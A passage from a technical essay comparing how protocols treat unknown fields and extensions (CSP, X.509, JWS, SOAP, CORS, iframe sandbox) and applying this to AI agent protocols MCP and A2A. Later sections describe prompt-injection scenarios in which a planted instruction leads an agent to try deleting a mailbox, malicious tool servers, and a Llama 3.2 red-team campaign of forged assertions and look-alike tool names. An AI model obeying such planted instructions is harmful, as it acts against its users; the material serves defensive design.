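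For years, Internet Explorer 11 was the most important example. It supported only the part of Content Security Policy (CSP) that isolates a page in a sandbox, and only under an older experimental header name, so a site's policy on scripts had no effect. The page looked the same as in a newer browser, so neither the user nor the site's owner had an obvious sign that the protection was missing.

The designers of CSP accepted this. They meant CSP as a second layer of defence, behind the careful handling of user input that every site needs. If older browsers had refused to show pages with an unfamiliar security header, no large site could have used CSP until nearly all its visitors had upgraded. The must-ignore rule let sites immediately protect visitors whose browsers supported CSP, while pages still worked for everyone else.

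A later addition to CSP deals with old browsers more deliberately. A site can put a random value, called a nonce, in its policy and on each script it approves. Browsers that know only the first version of CSP don't recognise nonces and would block every script written directly into the page, including the approved ones. The site can therefore add the permission `unsafe-inline`, which allows all such scripts, so the page works in older browsers but with weaker protection. Newer browsers ignore that permission when they find a nonce and still block inline scripts the site hasn't approved.

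If a proxy deletes response headers that it doesn't recognise, even an up-to-date browser loses these protections, because it receives no policy to enforce. A default-deny rule that strips unknown fields can therefore make a page less safe, much as a BGP permit list could remove the attribute that prevents misdirected routes.

### Forwarding, discarding and misreading

Forwarding faulty attributes caused the distant outages in BGP only because routers that received them ended the session. The attributes would have done little harm if every receiving router had withdrawn one route instead. Forwarding alone is enough to cause attribute escape, in which an attribute that may be valid reaches a network that should never have received it.

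Silent discarding did harm in Tor and in old browsers for almost opposite reasons. Tor leaked information because the messages had already crossed the network when the client dropped them, while old browsers left visitors unprotected because they never acted on the CSP header. A warning in a log would have helped little in Tor, since its clients discard so much ordinary data. A report that a browser had ignored the policy would at least have told the site's owner which visitors were unprotected.

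Request smuggling, content sniffing and the 2023 BGP incident all arose from differing interpretations of the same data. In the BGP incident, some routers treated a valid attribute as corrupt. Neither forwarding nor blocking unknown data would have fully solved these problems, because each program treated the data it received as known.

Only Tor's repair removes the general tolerance of unknown messages, and only at the client. BGP kept forwarding and reduced the penalty for errors, HTTP became strict about message boundaries, and browsers let each site choose whether to be strict. These histories all record failures, though, and nobody counted the far more numerous times a router or browser ignored or forwarded something unfamiliar and nothing went wrong.

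## Can new features be admitted without one rule for everything unknown?

BGP avoids a single rule for unknown attributes by leaving the choice to each attribute's designer. In several other standards, the decision depends on the feature, who vouches for it, or permission the receiver has already given. Developers have started to propose similar designs for agents.

### Marking what a receiver must understand

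An X.509 certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to a name, such as a website's address. A certificate authority issues it, and a browser checks it before trusting the site. A certificate can include extensions, each with an identifying number and a flag that marks it as critical or non-critical. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) requires software to "reject the certificate if it encounters a critical extension it does not recognize". A non-critical extension "MAY be ignored if it is not recognized". Software must process any extension it does recognise, whether or not the extension is critical.

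Suppose a CA invents an extension in 2026 that restricts a certificate to test purchases, and marks it critical. A browser from 2020 then connects to a shop that uses such a certificate:

1. The browser looks up the extension's number and doesn't find it among those it supports.
2. It reads the flag, which marks the extension as critical.
3. It rejects the certificate, even if the signature is valid, the dates are current and the name matches the shop's address.

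Without the flag, the old browser could have skipped the restriction and accepted the certificate for real purchases. Suppose instead that the new extension contains only a link to the shop's logo, and the CA marks it non-critical. The browser doesn't recognise this number either, but it can skip the extension and check the signature, dates and name. The customer reaches the shop without seeing the logo.

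If a CA doesn't set the flag, the extension counts as non-critical, so forgetting the flag lets software ignore an extension it doesn't recognise. Cooper also requires all conforming applications to recognise eight extensions, including one that limits what a key may do, so CAs can safely mark these as critical. For other extensions, Cooper warns that marking them critical may prevent the certificate from working in general use. This probably discourages public CAs from inventing new critical restrictions, since customers with older software would lose access.

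*JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, 2015) gives signed JSON data a similar marker. JWS is a common format for login tokens. Its header can include `crit`, a list of extensions that the recipient must understand. In the standard's example, the list contains `exp`, an expiry time. If the recipient doesn't support everything on the list, "then the JWS is invalid". The recipient ignores other header fields that it doesn't recognise.

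SOAP, an older XML format for messages between programs, lets a sender put `mustUnderstand="true"` on any block in a message's header. The W3C, the web standards body that maintains SOAP, requires the receiver to "either process the header block or not process the SOAP message at all". The receiver must check every marked block before it starts processing the message, so it won't carry out part of a request and then reach a marked block it doesn't understand. The error it returns should name the blocks it did not understand.

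If a client used such a block to mark a payment as simulated, an old server would return an error instead of making a real payment. A2A's `required` flag doesn't give clients this protection.

SOAP also lets the sender address each header block to a particular role, and a marker on the block binds only the programs that act in that role. An intermediary that doesn't understand an optional block addressed to it removes the block before forwarding the message, unless the sender has marked the block for relay. It normally forwards blocks addressed to others. MCP has no general equivalent, so a client can't specify which programs along the route have to understand a new field.

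### False markers and unread markers

The main objection to these markers is that the sender sets them, and the sender may be the adversary. Someone who wants to escape a restriction could mark it as optional, and older software would skip it.

A signature prevents lying about whether an extension is critical, as long as the person who would benefit from the lie is not the signer. The shop presents its certificate, but the certificate authority (CA) wrote and signed it, including the extensions and their flags. If the shop's owner changes a flag from critical to non-critical, the signature no longer matches and the browser rejects the certificate. For the same reason, Jones requires `crit` to be in the part of the header that the signature protects. SOAP has no built-in signatures, although developers can add them as an extension. Without one, a dishonest intermediary could delete the marker.

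As with signed tool descriptions, the signature doesn't show that the signer is honest. Signatures are good enough for websites because browser makers choose which certificate authorities to trust and can remove one that misbehaves. An agent that connects to an unfamiliar tool server has no comparable party to rely on. A malicious server could sign its own messages, label a planted instruction as optional, and pass every signature check.

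Even an accurate marker is less useful to a gateway than to an endpoint, because an optional field may still contain confidential data or text that a language model will read. The marker could help a gateway decide when to strip a field, since removing an optional field should not change the meaning of the rest of the message. But if a signature covers the field, removing it invalidates the signature, so the gateway has to pass or reject the whole message.

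Markers also fail when software doesn't read them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59420* (2025) reports that Authlib, a Python library for login systems, accepted tokens whose `crit` list contained extensions it did not know. OSV's *CVE-2026-32597* (2026) describes the same fault in PyJWT, another Python library, and OSV's *CVE-2026-35042* (2026) describes it in fast-jwt. All three faults were reported more than ten years after the standard was published. A library that never reads `crit` handles ordinary tokens correctly, so developers could easily miss the fault, as Thomson and Pauly would predict for a rarely used mechanism.

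INCIBE warns that if a company's software is written in several languages, one program may reject a token that another accepts. The same kind of disagreement makes request smuggling possible.

Developers can also switch off the protection by accident. Debian's *types.CritOption.md*, the documentation for another signing library, describes an option for listing additional `crit` names as recognised. The library still doesn't process those extensions, and the documentation tells developers to do so themselves. Someone who uses the option only to get rid of an error could therefore make the library silently accept input it was right to reject.

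### Asking before sending

Web pages often need to send requests to other sites. This is risky because the user may be logged in to the other site, which could mistake a hostile page's request for the user's own. Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) lets a site permit such requests. Before sending an unusual request, the browser asks the other site's server for permission in a separate message called a preflight.

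In an example from http.dev's *Access-Control-Allow-Methods*, a page wants to send a `PUT` request, which typically replaces stored data. The browser first sends an `OPTIONS` request that names the page's site and the method `PUT`. The server replies that this site may use `GET`, `POST`, `PUT` and `DELETE`, and that the browser may remember this answer for two hours. The browser then sends the `PUT`. If the server had listed only `GET` and `POST`, the browser would have reported a network error to the page and never sent the `PUT`.

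WHATWG, which maintains the standard for how browsers fetch data, explains that the preflight exists "to ensure the fetched resource is familiar with the CORS protocol". A server that predates CORS won't include the necessary permission in its reply, and the browser treats this as a refusal, so the old server is protected without an update. A must-understand marker, by contrast, works only if the old receiver's developers wrote code to obey it.

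Browsers keep a safelist of requests they can send without asking permission first. Most are kinds that pages could already send before CORS existed, such as ordinary form submissions, and asking about these would have broken working sites. *Strengthen requirements on CORS-safelisted request-headers* (van Kesteren, 2018) narrowed the exemption so that hostile pages could do less without permission.

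Each preflight adds a delay, so there is also pressure to exempt more requests. Reschke (2024) pointed out that browsers send preflights even for some methods that HTTP defines as safe, meaning that they should only read data. He wanted to exempt these methods, especially `QUERY`, which was still in development. That would save time, but it would also let pages send old servers a method that their developers had never planned for.

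A permission system can make new features easier to add. Petros proposed letting browsers send preflights when a user moves from one page to another. The change has no visible effect by itself, but it would prepare for web forms that send `PUT` requests, which could then reach only servers that had agreed to them.

However, a preflight covers only the kind of request, because it contains the method and the names of any unusual headers but not their values or the request body. It also restricts only browsers. Any other program can send a `PUT` directly, so the server still has to check who is allowed to change its data.

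Like CORS, MCP's capability negotiation relies on prior consent. In CORS, the browser asks the server that could be harmed, but MCP's client and server can agree on capabilities without asking the gateway that inspects their messages.

### Withholding powers

An iframe displays one web page inside another. If the outer page's developer adds the `sandbox` attribute, the browser disables scripts, forms and several other features in the frame, as WHATWG's *The iframe element* explains. The browser also treats the framed page as if it came from a separate site. The developer can restore features individually with tokens such as `allow-scripts` and `allow-popups`.

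Suppose a developer wrote `sandbox="allow-scripts"` in 2020 and browser makers invent a new power in 2027, with its own token. The old page doesn't include that token, so the framed page doesn't get the power. If the attribute listed forbidden powers instead, the developer would have to update it to block the new one.

This works only if browser makers put the new power under the sandbox's control. If they don't, a framed page that can run scripts may use it at once. Browsers can also be slow to enforce restrictions already in the standard. Fulgham (2017), in *[META] Implement missing iframe sandbox flags*, listed five restrictions that WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, did not yet support. One was the default ban on modal dialogs, the pop-up messages that block a page until the user responds.

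Like other new protections, the sandbox also had no effect in browsers that predated it. According to Web Platform DX's *Sandboxed iframes*, Chrome began to support it in May 2010 and Firefox in November 2012. For two and a half years, the same frame could be restricted in Chrome and unrestricted in Firefox.

A browser that supports the sandbox but not one of its newer tokens fails more safely. WebKit describes a later token that frees pop-up windows from the sandbox's restrictions, so that an advertiser's page can work normally when it opens from a sandboxed advert. A browser that doesn't recognise this token keeps the restrictions, so the page may not work properly but gets no extra powers. Software can therefore usually ignore an unfamiliar permission safely, but it can cause harm by ignoring an unfamiliar restriction.

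### Admitting servers and tools

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes adding prior approval to MCP. Metere works at Enclawed, which makes a security-focused agent gateway. The company wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without letting the model use every tool they offer. The resulting design checks the server first, then each tool call.

For the first check, the server publishes a small signed document, called an assertion, at a fixed web address. It contains the server's identity and its clearance, a level that indicates how sensitive the data it handles may be. The host has a fixed list of trusted signing keys and verifies that:

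- the document is for an MCP server and has a signature;
- the signing key is on the host's list, has not expired and may vouch for the stated clearance;
- the signature matches the document;
- the clearance is high enough for the task;
- the server's web address is one that the document covers, if the document lists any.

In strict mode, the host refuses the server if any of these checks fails. In a more permissive mode, it reports a warning, and the operator's software can continue.

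For the second check, the operator lists the tools that the agent may use on each server. The host refuses calls to any other tool before sending anything over the network, even if the server advertises that tool. If a planted instruction leads the model to try to delete every message in a mailbox, and the list contains only tools for reading and drafting email, the host refuses the call.

Metere acknowledges that public servers do not publish these assertions yet. For Gmail, the case that motivated the design, Enclawed instead relies on its own signed software component, which contains the server's address and the list of permitted tools. The tool list therefore provides most of the new protection there.

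To test both checks, Metere had the language model Llama 3.2 invent inputs that might get past them. It produced 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 distinct forged assertions. The tool names used tricks such as extra spaces, look-alike letters and slight misspellings of permitted names. The host denied every name and assertion, and none of the denied tool calls reached the network.

These numbers are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The host accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches one on the list, and the model had no trusted key to sign a forgery with. As Metere notes, the result doesn't depend on how clever the attacking model is. The campaign could reveal a programming error but was unlikely to reveal a design flaw. A much smaller set of tests was more useful because it showed that an earlier version failed to tie an assertion to particular web addresses.

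The tests also don't measure how much legitimate work the design would block. The smaller set included only two permitted tool names and two valid assertions. A separate live test sent one permitted call to Gmail. Metere did not test legitimate new message types, fields or extensions, and the design has no rule for them. A call to a permitted tool that also contained `inputResponses` would presumably pass, because neither check examines that field.

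New tools are easier to predict. If an approved server adds a useful tool, the agent can't call it until the operator updates the list. As with Traefik's default, the model can still read the descriptions of tools it isn't allowed to call. Metere leaves rug pulls, in which an approved tool later changes, to separate monitoring software that would compare each tool with an earlier record.

The proposal itself contains a small example of the unknown-field problem. Its text requires hosts to ignore unknown fields in an assertion, but its formal schema forbids them. A host that follows the text would accept an assertion with a new field, while one that enforces the schema would reject it. None of the 11 official test cases includes an unknown field, so both hosts could pass every test despite this difference.

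### Describing extensions to software

A gateway could check more new features if it could look up which fields they add. Alexander left such a lookup out of MCP's extension framework. Similarly, an A2A agent card gives each extension's identifier and settings, but A2A has no standard way to describe the format of those settings.

The experimental *Extension Manifest Convention* would fill this gap for A2A. An extension's publisher puts a manifest, a file containing a schema for the extension's settings, at the extension's web address. A general-purpose validator reads an agent card, fetches each extension's manifest and checks the settings against the schema. It needs no code written for any particular extension.

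Four related protocols from the same project and seven of their sub-extensions publish manifests. A2A's maintainers have not adopted the idea, and the project had not yet submitted a formal proposal. An earlier A2A discussion of how to govern extensions left schema checks for later.

A schema can catch a missing field or a number where text belongs, but it may miss an inconsistency between two fields. In the project's example, an agent's settings require acceptance but omit the address where it should be sent, yet they pass the schema check. The project's remedy is to have the validator run checking tools supplied with each protocol. This catches more mistakes, but it brings back the dependence on protocol-specific software that the manifest was meant to avoid.

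The only schema a manifest must contain is the one for the settings in the agent card. Publishers can add schemas for requests and responses. A gateway may therefore have a schema for what an agent can declare about an extension but not for what the extension will later send.

The publisher also writes the schema and can make it as loose as it likes, even allowing any text in a field. The convention requires the address inside a manifest to match the address the validator fetched it from. This detects a misplaced copy but not a dishonest publisher. A publisher could also change the manifest after an operator has approved it.

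### Who decides, and who can lie

| Design | Who decides | What an old implementation does | What happens if the sender lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical certificate extension | The CA sets the flag | Rejects an unknown critical extension and may skip a non-critical one | The signature exposes later changes, but not a wrong flag from the CA |
| `crit` in signed JSON | The signer lists what the recipient must understand | Rejects the data, unless its library never reads `crit` | The signature exposes later changes, but not a dishonest signer |
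| SOAP `mustUnderstand` | The sender marks the block | Returns an error for an unknown marked block | SOAP has no built-in protection |
| CORS preflight | The receiving server | An old server gives no permission, so the browser sends nothing further | A page can't skip the browser's question, but other programs can |
| Iframe sandbox | The developer of the outer page | A browser that predates the sandbox applies no restrictions | The framed page can't grant itself a missing token |
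| Metere's admission checks | The host's operator, who also chooses the trusted signers | A host without the checks connects as before | A forged assertion fails, but an approved server can still misbehave |
| *Extension Manifest Convention* | The publisher writes the schema, and the validator's operator decides how to use the result | Ignores the manifest | A loose schema lets almost anything pass |

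Lying has the least effect when the person who decides what to allow doesn't rely on the sender's description, as when an operator lists permitted tools or a developer grants powers to a frame. Both have to know in advance what they want to allow, so a useful new feature is unavailable until they approve it. Markers and schemas require less work from the receiver, but the receiver has to trust whoever wrote them. None of these designs inspects all the content it lets through, so a valid message can still mislead a model.

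A must-understand marker would also be hard to add to a protocol already in use. An A2A agent built today would probably ignore the marker along with the field it marked, since A2A recommends ignoring unrecognised fields. A new protocol version could introduce the marker more safely, because older software should return an error for versions it doesn't support.
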